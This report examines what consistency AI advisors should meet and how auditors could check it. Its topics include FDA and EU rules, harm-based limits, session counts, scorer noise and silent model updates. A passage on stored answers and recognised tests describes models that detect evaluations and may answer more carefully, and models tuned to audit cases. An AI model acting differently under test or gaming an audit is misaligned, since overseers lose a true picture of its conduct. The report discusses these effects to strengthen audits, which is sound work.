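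An advisor should still give a definite answer when a question has one. A taxpayer who asks what refund the rules allow needs the right figure, and a chatbot that always replied "it depends" would be consistent but useless. A model's inconsistent answers don't show that a question is open, because models sometimes give inconsistent answers to questions with one correct answer. Someone has to establish that the question is open from guidelines, evidence or the views of competent professionals. Even on an open question, an advisor should know what the client has already decided. If a patient restarted a drug last week on reasonable advice, a slight preference for stopping it in a new session is no reason to tell her to stop.

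## How consistent should an AI advisor be required to be?

US and EU regulators now mention consistency in their documents on AI, but neither the US guidance on AI medical devices nor the EU's AI Act limits how often an advisor may contradict itself. Anyone setting a numerical limit has to choose a standard first. An AI advisor could be required to agree with itself as often as typical professionals agree with each other, or as often as a single professional agrees with himself or herself. It could also be required to meet a limit that depends on the harm a contradiction would cause, or to give identical advice on identical facts.

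### What current rules require

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addresses consistency most directly. It recommends that manufacturers evaluate repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate", because such studies help the agency judge how uncertain a device's output is. But manufacturers choose their own criteria for success and justify them clinically, so the guidance sets no required level of agreement. It also isn't binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

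In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including language models. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, lists ten areas that manufacturers might have to test. One is whether a device's answers stay consistent when a question is repeated, paraphrased or given with its information in a different order. Manufacturers would set their acceptance criteria in advance.

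All of this is tentative. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the discussion paper, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how many chatbots would count as medical devices.

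The EU's AI Act is binding but loosely worded. Article 15, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently "in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. This mostly means that their performance must not deteriorate. A system that gets 90% of cases right every month fits the description, even if a person who asks twice gets two different answers. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", a phrase that a court might extend to contradictory advice. Providers must declare how accurate their systems are, but Article 15 doesn't specifically require them to declare how often two sessions give the same answer.

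Recital 74 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, ties the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to a system's purpose and to the state of the art. The level could therefore rise as models improve. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

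None of this applies yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of the listed uses. For some of the regulated products, the Commission must also specify which of the Act's requirements it may limit, according to a timeline from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026). An ordinary chatbot that answers a question about a pension may fall outside both groups.

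The European rules on investment advice described earlier already apply to software, but they set no limit on contradictions either.

### Matching professionals

The most familiar standard would let an AI advisor contradict itself as often as two typical professionals contradict each other. The FDA is considering a similar comparison for the quality of a device's answers. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's suggestion that a device might have to do as well as a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The best argument for the consistency standard is that patients who switched from doctors to a chatbot would depend on luck no more than before. A stricter rule might keep a useful advisor off the market while patients went on seeing doctors who are less consistent.

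Human agreement is sometimes poor, however. Two pathologists in B-Path agreed on atypia 43% of the time, so a model could contradict itself on 57% of such readings and still pass. The standard also compares different people with a single model, which is the flaw described earlier. The FDA also raises the question of whether to compare a device with generalists or specialists. For everyday advice, such as what to do about a sore back, hardly anyone has measured how often professionals agree.

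Comparing a model's consistency with how often a single professional agrees with their own earlier judgments avoids that flaw, but few such figures exist, and the standard they set can be nearly as lenient. Pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings of atypia 53% of the time, so a model held to that standard could still contradict itself on 47% of readings.

Retests also overstate how much inconsistency a returning patient sees. A doctor who sees the same patient in January and June has her January notes and may remember the visit, so she will seldom reverse her advice by accident. Researchers who measure self-agreement take away the notes and wait for the memory to fade. A chatbot without a memory feature always works under these conditions. If it only matched the doctor's retest score, its users would see more contradictions than her patients do.

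### Setting the limit by harm

Another approach is to allow fewer contradictions where they would do more harm. The FDA's discussion paper contains a framework that could support this, which Innolitics describes as a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the software acts, from providing information to treating a patient without supervision, and the other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong answer would be. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or on how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation doesn't lower its rank, and advice to patients may rank higher because they can't easily check it.

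The case for this approach is that a contradiction matters because of the harm it does to people. Suppose contradictory advice about chest pain does 20 times as much harm as contradictory advice about a rash. A 1% limit for chest pain and a 20% limit for rashes would then allow the same expected harm per person who asks. A single limit of 5% would be too lax about chest pain and too strict about rashes. Laboratory regulators already accept this reasoning when they require a perfect score for blood groups and 80% for most other tests.

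But somebody has to estimate the harm, and the FDA's grid is only a partial guide because it rates the consequences of a wrong answer, and contradictory answers aren't always wrong. Two patients who hear opposite but defensible advice about a painful knee may both do well. Covington also notes that the FDA has not explained how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, so the grid can be used to rank questions but not to set a limit for any of them. A conversation can also move from one part of the grid to another, as when a question about heartburn turns into one about chest pain.

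### Identical advice on identical facts

The strictest standard would require an AI advisor to give the same advice whenever it gets the same facts, just as a calculator must give the same total for the same figures. Its principle is the clearest, because opening a new session could not justify different advice. It is also the simplest rule to state, since every contradiction is a failure and nobody has to estimate harm or find out how often doctors agree.

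The main weakness of requiring a model to repeat its answers is that a developer can comply without improving the advice. A model that stored its first answers and repeated them would pass even if they were wrong. Landon and colleagues warn that doctors who treat a language model as a "deterministic calculator" may be "lulled into false certainty", and a model that always repeated its answers would be easier to treat that way.

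The rule is also hard to apply, because people seldom describe the same facts in the same words. A patient who asks about the same pain twice will word it differently the second time, so a rule that covers only identical prompts would do little for her. If the rule also covers rewordings, someone has to decide which descriptions contain the same facts, such as whether "a bit breathless" means the same as "short of breath".

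### Should AI advisors meet a stricter standard than people?

A popular chatbot advises far more people than any doctor, but that alone doesn't call for a stricter standard, because the size of the audience doesn't change the risk that each person faces. Suppose 10,000 doctors see 1,000 patients each, and would contradict themselves in 10% of cases if they reviewed them again. One model that advises all 10 million patients and contradicts itself at the same rate would produce the same number of contradictions.

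Scale changes the cost of improvement. If a developer spends $1 million to make a model used by 10 million patients more consistent, that comes to 10 cents per patient. The same sum divided among 10,000 doctors is $100 each, which would pay for very little training. Scale is therefore a good reason to demand improvements that a profession couldn't afford. It is an even better reason to demand accuracy, since a widely used model that repeats one wrong answer misleads far more people than one mistaken doctor.

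Consistency is also much easier to measure in AI models than in human professionals. For a single study, Shyr and colleagues generated 912,000 replies to 608 cases, while the B-Path researchers had to wait at least nine months to collect just under 3,000 repeat readings. It is therefore reasonable to require developers to measure how often their models contradict themselves and to publish the rate, though they may not be able to lower it as easily.

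An AI system can reduce inconsistency by running a question several times in the background and giving the most common answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of runs, so two sessions conflict 32% of the time. If each session instead reports the majority of nine independent runs, it will answer "yes" 98% of the time, and two sessions will conflict only 4% of the time. But if the model answers "yes" in 55% of runs, the majority of nine will be "yes" only 62% of the time, and conflicts will fall from about 50% to 47%. Voting therefore works well when a model already gives one answer much more often than the other, though it takes roughly nine times as much computing. It barely helps with close decisions, and it makes the more common answer more consistent even when that answer is wrong.

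People tolerate some inconsistency in doctors and judges because nobody can work without ever being tired or rushed. Language models don't get tired. Their inconsistency comes largely from random sampling, which developers choose to use, although some comes from rounding differences on shared servers, which are harder to remove. It makes sense to be less tolerant of a contradiction that the developer could have prevented.

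These arguments justify holding AI advisors to a stricter standard than people on questions with a clear answer, where developers can often improve consistency with little effort. They are much weaker for close decisions, where a developer could make the verdict stable only by choosing one arbitrarily. A limit based on harm is the best of the four standards, if it also accounts for the kind of question. How consistently professionals agree with themselves can then serve as a minimum. A model that contradicts itself more often than a doctor does on the same cases should have to improve, even if it is within the limit for that level of harm.

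### An illustration with three tiers

The following example shows how such a standard could work. Its limits are invented, and neither the human studies nor the current rules require them.

For a question with two possible answers, the earlier formula for pairwise disagreement, D = 2p(1 − p), also gives the majority share p that a model needs to meet a limit:

p = (1 + √(1 − 2D)) ÷ 2

p must be at least 97.4% for a 5% limit (√0.90 ≈ 0.949) and at least 99.5% for a 1% limit (√0.98 ≈ 0.990). In 1,000 sessions, the rarer answer could appear about 26 times under the 5% limit and 5 times under the 1% limit.

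| Kind of question | What has to stay the same | Limit on pairwise disagreement | Majority share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled question | The answer | 5%, or 1% if a wrong answer could do serious harm | 97.4%, or 99.5% |
| Judgment call | The options, the risks and the degree of uncertainty | 5% for each | 97.4% for each |
| Urgent danger sign | The referral and how urgent it is | 1% | 99.5%, and the majority answer must be the referral |

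The limit has to apply to each question separately, because a low average can hide questions on which the model is very inconsistent. If a model chose at random between two answers on 10 questions out of 100, and always gave the same answer to each of the other 90, its average disagreement would be 5%.

One of the hospital cases that Landon and colleagues used shows how the tiers differ. A 72-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat that raises her risk of a stroke. She has come into hospital with a bleeding ulcer, and doctors have sealed the blood vessel. On her second day there are no signs of bleeding and she is eager to go home. Three of the six models usually recommended restarting apixaban before she left, mainly because the doctors had stopped the bleeding. The other three usually recommended waiting anywhere from 4 to 14 days because the ulcer needed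 time to heal.

Guidelines don't settle this decision, so it is a judgment call. If a guideline later settled her exact situation, the decision would move to the settled tier. In every session, the model would have to give the same account of her options, the risks of a stroke and another bleed, and how close the decision is, but its own slight preference could vary.

The six models' results would look different under this tier than under a rule that requires identical verdicts. OpenEvidence recommended restarting in all five sessions, so it would pass that rule. But its replies were the only ones that omitted the patient's own stroke risk, which the judgment-call tier requires. OpenAI's o1 split three to two, and it could have passed the judgment-call tier if all five replies had described the same close decision. All six models would have failed this tier because none of their replies mentioned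 the uncertainty, and a limit on disagreement would not have caught such a consistent omission. A judgment-call standard therefore needs a list of what a good answer must contain, as well as a limit on how much the content may change.

A standard that lists many required parts is harder to meet than it appears. If an answer has five required parts, and each differs between two sessions 5% of the time, independently of the others, the two answers will differ somewhere 23% of the time. For whole answers to differ only 5% of the time, each part could differ only about 1% of the time.

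Letting the model's preference vary also has a drawback, because the decision of a patient who simply follows it still depends on luck. The model could reduce the role of luck by asking, before it expresses a preference, whether she is more afraid of a stroke or of another bleed.

Suppose she later asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee while the ulcer heals. The settled answer is no, because ibuprofen can make ulcers bleed. The limit on inconsistency applies to the answer itself, and the possible harm justifies setting it at 1%. A model that answered "yes" every time would meet the limit, so its accuracy would have to be tested separately.

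A week after going home, she tells the chatbot that she is vomiting blood. She needs emergency care. The model can explain this in different ways, but it has to send her to hospital in at least 99.5% of sessions. Even then, up to 5 people in every 1,000 with her symptoms would not get the referral, which may be too many. A developer could reach 100% by having the model send everyone to hospital, but unnecessary referrals also do harm, and the FDA's discussion paper treats them as failures. The tier therefore also needs cases with harmless symptoms, in which the model has to avoid sending people to hospital just as reliably.

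Current models may be able to meet limits of this size on some questions. In the study of lung and breathing problems described earlier, ChatGPT-5.5 gave directly contradictory answers on fewer than 1% of questions. But that figure is an average, and the model could still be very inconsistent on individual questions.

Deciding which tier a question belongs to may be the hardest part. A developer whose model answers a settled question inconsistently has an incentive to classify it as a judgment call, so independent experts should sort the questions before anyone sees the model's answers. The model also has to identify the tier during a conversation. If the woman asks when to restart apixaban and mentions in passing that her stools have turned black, a possible sign of bleeding, the question is no longer a judgment call, and the model has to give the referral first.

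## How could a required level of consistency be checked?

Auditors could check a limit on contradictions by adapting the noise audit that the insurance company ran on its underwriters, comparing separate AI sessions instead of separate employees. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, which summarises an appendix to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, describes how the audit works with people. A project team writes realistic cases, asks the organisation's leaders in advance how much disagreement they would accept, and has everyone judge the cases at the same time without conferring. With AI, independent judgments are easy to get by using a fresh session for each one. The harder tasks are choosing the cases, deciding what counts as a contradiction and making sure that the model tested is the one people use.

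### The steps of an audit

Suppose a hospital wants to know how consistently a chatbot advises patients about their medicines. An audit could go as follows:

1. The hospital sets its limits and agrees to accept the result before anyone runs a session.
2. Doctors and pharmacists draw cases at random from questions that patients really ask. Picking only hard cases would overstate the inconsistency, as B-Path's slides did for ordinary biopsies.
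3. At least two professionals, working separately and without seeing the model's answers, mark each case as settled, open or urgent.
4. They write down which differences matter. On a settled question, these might be the drug, the dose and the deadline. On an open one, they would be the options, the risks and how close the decision is.
5. The auditors put each case to the model in many fresh sessions, in random order and over several days.
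6. They do the same with reworded versions, once the professionals have confirmed that the facts are unchanged, and with retested versions, in which a patient answers a question such as "How bad is the pain?" a second time.
7. Scorers sort the replies by recommended action, without knowing which session or version each came from.
8. The auditors report the majority share and pairwise disagreement for every case, then the averages for each kind of question. They report separately how often the answers to settled questions were right.

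The retested versions need their own line in the results, because a patient's new answer may reflect a real change. (For financial advice, Bakshi and colleagues released their code and all 77,014 replies, so a bank or regulator could run their retest on another adviser.)

Spreading the sessions over several days can reveal variation that sessions on a single afternoon would not show. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots' ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. But the order of the items also changed daily, which may explain part of the difference.

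Auditors should also try their scoring formula on invented results before relying on it. A quick trial would have exposed the fault in the formula for software agents mentioned earlier, in Princeton University's *Methodology*. That formula scores a task with 99 successes and one failure no higher than a task with 50 of each.

### How many sessions does each case need?

If a model departs from its usual answer in a share q of sessions, the chance that n sessions include at least one departure is

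1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Sessions on one case | Chance of seeing a departure if the rate is 5% | If the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Landon and colleagues used five sessions. If the departure rate were 5%, five sessions would include no departures more than three times in four. If the rate were 5% or higher, 59 sessions in a row with the same advice would happen less than 5% of the time, so such a run supports a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 sessions without a departure.

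The limits in the three-tier example were on pairwise disagreement, which is roughly twice the departure rate when departures are rare. Checking them therefore takes about twice as many sessions as checking the same limits on the departure rate. A 5% limit on pairwise disagreement takes 116 sessions without a departure, and a 1% limit takes 595.

A rule that allows no departures would often fail good models. A model that departs in only 1% of sessions would fail the 59-session test 45% of the time. Allowing up to two departures in 124 sessions gives the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and the same model would fail only 13% of the time. The auditors have to choose the rule in advance, because otherwise a developer could keep adding sessions after a bad result until the model passed.

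This arithmetic assumes that the observations are independent. Microsoft's *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots understand office documents. It collected three sets of answers from each chatbot and graded each set three times, but did not count these as nine independent results, because any flaw in an answer affects all three of its gradings.

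### Why one case cannot stand in for many

Running one case thousands of times measures consistency precisely for that case but gives almost no information about the others. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a model chooses at random between two answers on 10 questions out of 100 and never varies on the other 90. An auditor who picks one question at random and runs it 5,900 times has a 90% chance of finding no inconsistency. Running all 100 questions 59 times each takes the same number of sessions and would almost certainly reveal all 10 inconsistent ones.

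Extra sessions can't make up for a small sample of questions. If a large pool of questions had the same mix, average pairwise disagreement would be 5%, with a standard deviation between questions of 15 percentage points. An estimate from ten randomly chosen questions would have a standard error of at least 4.7 points (15 ÷ √10), no matter how many sessions the auditor added. With 100 questions, the standard error could fall to about 1.5 points.

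The table also applies to sampling cases. If an auditor draws 59 cases at random and finds none unstable, that supports the claim that fewer than 5% of such cases are unstable. Running each case 59 times takes 3,481 sessions, which is a lot of work for a panel of doctors but not for a computer.

An average can still hide the unstable cases, and it can make the typical case look much less stable than it is. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The models departed from their most common verdict in 13.6% of trials on average, but the median rate was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. The worst task reached 56%, which was possible because ties counted as a third verdict.

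### When the scorer is inconsistent

An audit with thousands of replies will probably use another language model to classify them, and that model's mistakes can look like contradictions in the advice. Suppose an advisor recommends the same thing every time, but the model misclassifies 5% of its replies at random. Two replies will then seem to conflict 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), and the advisor will fail a standard that allows conflicts in at most 5% of pairs.

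Yagubyan's models were acting as scorers of this kind. They were small and are now old, the answers they compared were deliberately close in quality, and the order of the two answers changed from trial to trial. These conditions probably made the verdicts change more often. On average, it took 11 gradings for the majority verdict to match the verdict from all 50 trials 95% of the time.

Repeating the grading doesn't help if the scorer makes the same mistake every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. One model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and the other for 92.3%, yet their correlations with human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low correlations.

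Scorers also differ from one another. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared 12 models marking the same essays, and the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points out of 1,000 on average. Replacing a scorer with a newer version changed the marks by up to 133 points. Auditors who change their scorer during an audit could therefore mistake a change in the scoring for a change in the advisor.

Advice may be especially hard to score. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that six models were less reliable at judging the safety of advice in regulated fields such as finance than at spotting openly violent content. Their verdicts could change when the researchers translated or paraphrased a reply. One model gave each piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, but apparently because it gave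 every reply the same verdict, so its consistency is not evidence that it could tell safe advice from unsafe.

The medical results are better when the scorer only checks items on a list. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an automated scorer matched trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 items, though all the replies came from one model. *MedRealMM* (2026) compared three scorers on medical checklists and found agreement above 0.8 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa. The scorers agreed with physicians about as well as with one another.

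Even 95.4% agreement between the scorer and the annotators may be too low for a consistency audit. If the remaining 4.6% were independent random errors by the scorer, it would score identical pieces of advice differently about 9% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes, though. Physicians in *JHealthBench-L* (2026) agreed with each other on only 75.6% of the items they both scored.

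*JHealthBench-L* ruled out any automated scorer whose three gradings agreed on less than 90% of items. That is a sensible minimum, but auditors also need to compare the scorer with professionals. *AI Consilium* recommends making this comparison separately for each criterion, since a scorer may recognise a dose reliably and still miss whether the reply conveyed the uncertainty. For a consistency audit, professionals could read every reply that the scorer puts in the minority, to find which contradictions are false alarms, and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many real contradictions the scorer misses.

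With a good scorer, grading noise need not dominate the results. In the Microsoft benchmark, asking a chatbot again changed its average score 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as regrading the same answers. With a scorer like that, it makes sense to spend more of the budget on new sessions than on regrading.

### Testing the product that people use

Researchers usually query models through an API, which lets software send prompts directly. This is cheaper than typing them into a website and gives more control over the settings. But the consumer product may add hidden instructions, search the web differently or switch between models, so a good result through the API may not apply to the product.

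In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 117 real shopping questions, such as which phone has the best camera. They put each question three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the two companies' APIs and Google's AI Overviews. They sent the question to the matching API as soon as a website had answered. On average, only 12.0% of the web domains that ChatGPT's website or API cited for a question appeared in both answers. For Gemini the figure was 14.8%.

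Part of this gap is ordinary variation, because repeated answers from the same website shared only 26.0% of their cited domains on ChatGPT and 29.8% on Gemini. Switching to the API roughly halved that overlap. These figures compare sources, so they don't show how often the API would have recommended a different phone. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the ChatGPT website and API used the same model.

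The websites' product recommendations varied too. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared an average of 17.8% of their products, although this is an underestimate because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusions and found large differences in behaviour between the API and chat versions of the same OpenAI model. An audit meant to protect patients who use a chatbot's website or app should therefore include sessions there, even if most of its sessions go through the API.

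### When the model changes after the audit

An audit describes a model as it was during the test, and the provider can change the model a week later. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit three times over 13 months, asking models to decide whether to invest in start-ups. After a year, three of the four original models were no longer available in the same way. The fourth still had the same name, including its version date, but gave significantly different results. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini used identical prompts each time, which rules out rewording as the cause, but could not identify what had caused the change.

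Outsiders have little chance of checking whether an AI model meets a required level of consistency. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model it serves is the one covered by its published safety evaluations. None of the providers with a chatbot disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was using. DeepSeek used one model name for ten successive releases over 19 months, according to its public records.

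Continuous monitoring can catch some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. It compared the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens, which not every service reveals. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) doesn't need those probabilities. It finds prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model can noticeably shift its answers.

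These methods show that something has changed, but not whether the advice has. After an alarm, the auditors should therefore rerun a fixed set of advice cases. In the essay-marking study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. The auditors also need to know how much the old version's answers varied from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which a single version of GPT-3.5 disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time, and a single version of GPT-4 did so 7.0% of the time.

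### Stored answers and recognised tests

Once an audit's cases are public, a developer can train a model on them or store its answers, deliberately or by accident. The model will then be consistent on the test but may still contradict itself elsewhere. Coding tests suggest how large this gap can be. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of about 77% on a well-known set of software problems and 36% on a version that its organisers keep updating with new problems. The newer problems may also be harder, so stored answers may not explain the whole difference.

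Auditors can keep most of their cases secret, replace them regularly and change details that don't matter, such as a patient's name. They can also test for memorised text. *LLM Judges as Raters* gave models the first 150 words of essays, checked whether they continued with the original wording, and found no sign of memorisation. If a model is much more consistent on published cases than on new ones of the same kind, memorised answers are a likely reason.

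A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test before. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models of the time could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This matters for an audit if a model answers more carefully when it detects a test. Human noise audits have a similar problem, and the Uncertainty Project advises organisers to tell participants only that they are taking part in a "decision making study".

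Undercover queries, like the mystery visits to tax preparers, make an audit harder to recognize. In the shopping audit, for example, researchers sent questions that real people had written, using ordinary home internet addresses in the Netherlands, no account and a new browser profile for each session. This hides the auditor better than an API request with a neat list of symptoms, but it excludes users with accounts and stored memories.

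It is also hard to stay undercover while sending the same message 59 times. Rewording the message each time makes the test harder to detect, but then it is unclear whether differences in the advice come from the wording or would also occur between identical sessions. A reasonable compromise is to collect most of the data through the API and use a few hundred undercover sessions to check whether the consumer product gives the same advice about as often.

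### A statistical test for the average

Raj and colleagues offer a formal test of whether a model is consistent across many cases. For each case, the tester collects several outputs, gives every pair a similarity score from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. If Ū is the average over all M cases and s is the standard deviation between cases, the test statistic is

T = √M × (Ū − 1) ÷ s

A test statistic below about −1.64 rejects the hypothesis of perfect consistency at the 5% level. More cases make the test more reliable, and extra runs on one case can't replace them. For advice, a pair of replies could score 1 if both recommend the same action and 0 otherwise, so that 1 − Ū is the average pairwise disagreement.

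If a regulator allows some contradictions, auditors could replace the 1 in the formula with the required level, such as 0.95, and pass the model only if T is above 1.64. Testing for perfect consistency would be too strict, and refuting it takes no statistics, because with this scoring a single conflicting pair is enough. With 100 cases, an average agreement of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.10, T would be 3 and the model would pass. With an average of 0.96, T would be 1, which is too low to show that the model meets the required level.

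Passing the test would still mean only that average consistency meets the required level. The test assumes that every case has the same underlying level of consistency, which Yagubyan's results make doubtful. Auditors would need a separate limit for individual cases.

Raj and colleagues tried the method on software agents, not advisors. They counted two attempts as consistent if both succeeded or both failed, even if they failed in completely different ways. An audit of advice would have to compare the recommendations themselves.

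### Checks that need no answer key

Auditors can't look up the answers to some questions, and in some fields a model may know more than the people testing it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing such models for logical consistency. If two answers can't both be right, the tester has found a mistake without knowing which answer is wrong.

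The researchers found such mistakes in three fields. A chess program gave opposite assessments of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would improve in some years and worsen in others, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

Auditors could write similar rules for advice. A patient's chance of having a stroke within five years can't be lower than her chance within one year. If all other facts are the same, a longer fever shouldn't make a child's case less urgent, and a client who accepts more risk shouldn't be told to hold fewer stocks. The stroke rule follows from logic alone, but the other two depend on professional judgment, so professionals should approve them before auditors use them.

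These checks can reveal faults that repeating a prompt would miss. A model that always gives a 4% chance of a stroke within one year and a 3% chance within five is repeatable, but its two estimates can't both be right. But passing the checks doesn't prove that a model is right. A model that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question would pass a check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

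Paleka and colleagues extended the method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measuring how serious a contradiction is by the profit it would guarantee a gambler. If a model puts the chance of an event at 60% and the chance that it won't happen at 50%, someone could sell it bets on both sides and profit whatever the outcome. Forecasters that did better on these checks also tended to be more accurate. Logical consistency may therefore be a better guide to accuracy than repeatability, which had little connection with correctness in the medical tests described earlier. However, this finding about forecasts may not apply to advice.

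### Who could run the audits?

Developers can test their models most easily, because they know which version is running and can hold it fixed during an audit, but they also have the most to gain from choosing favourable cases. A hospital or bank can supply realistic cases and test the product in the form its patients or clients will use, but if it buys the model from a provider, it doesn't control when the model changes. An independent body could combine these strengths by holding the secret cases and testing every provider in the same way, much as approved programmes send samples to medical laboratories.

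Such a body would need enough access to run thousands of sessions, including some on the consumer product, and test accounts with the memory feature on and off. Every reply should identify the exact version that produced it, as Facchini recommends, and providers should announce changes in advance. Identifying the exact version is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a tester can confirm that the version hasn't changed.

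Auditors may also need legal protection. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that ban benchmarking or could discourage it by restricting competitive use. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour for tests done in good faith and in the public interest, possibly on condition that the tester notifies the provider within a set period. Auditors who send undercover queries would have to give that notice after the test.

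European Union regulators already have some of this power over ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine in August 2026, which means its provider must undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain. Those duties concern broad risks such as harm to consumers and don't set a limit on contradictory advice.

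Audit results should also expire. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and a result can count as evidence for up to a year. Facchini argues that changes to the model should trigger a new audit instead. A sensible rule for AI advice would be to repeat the full audit when a new version is announced, and to rerun a small set of cases whenever monitoring suggests an unannounced one.
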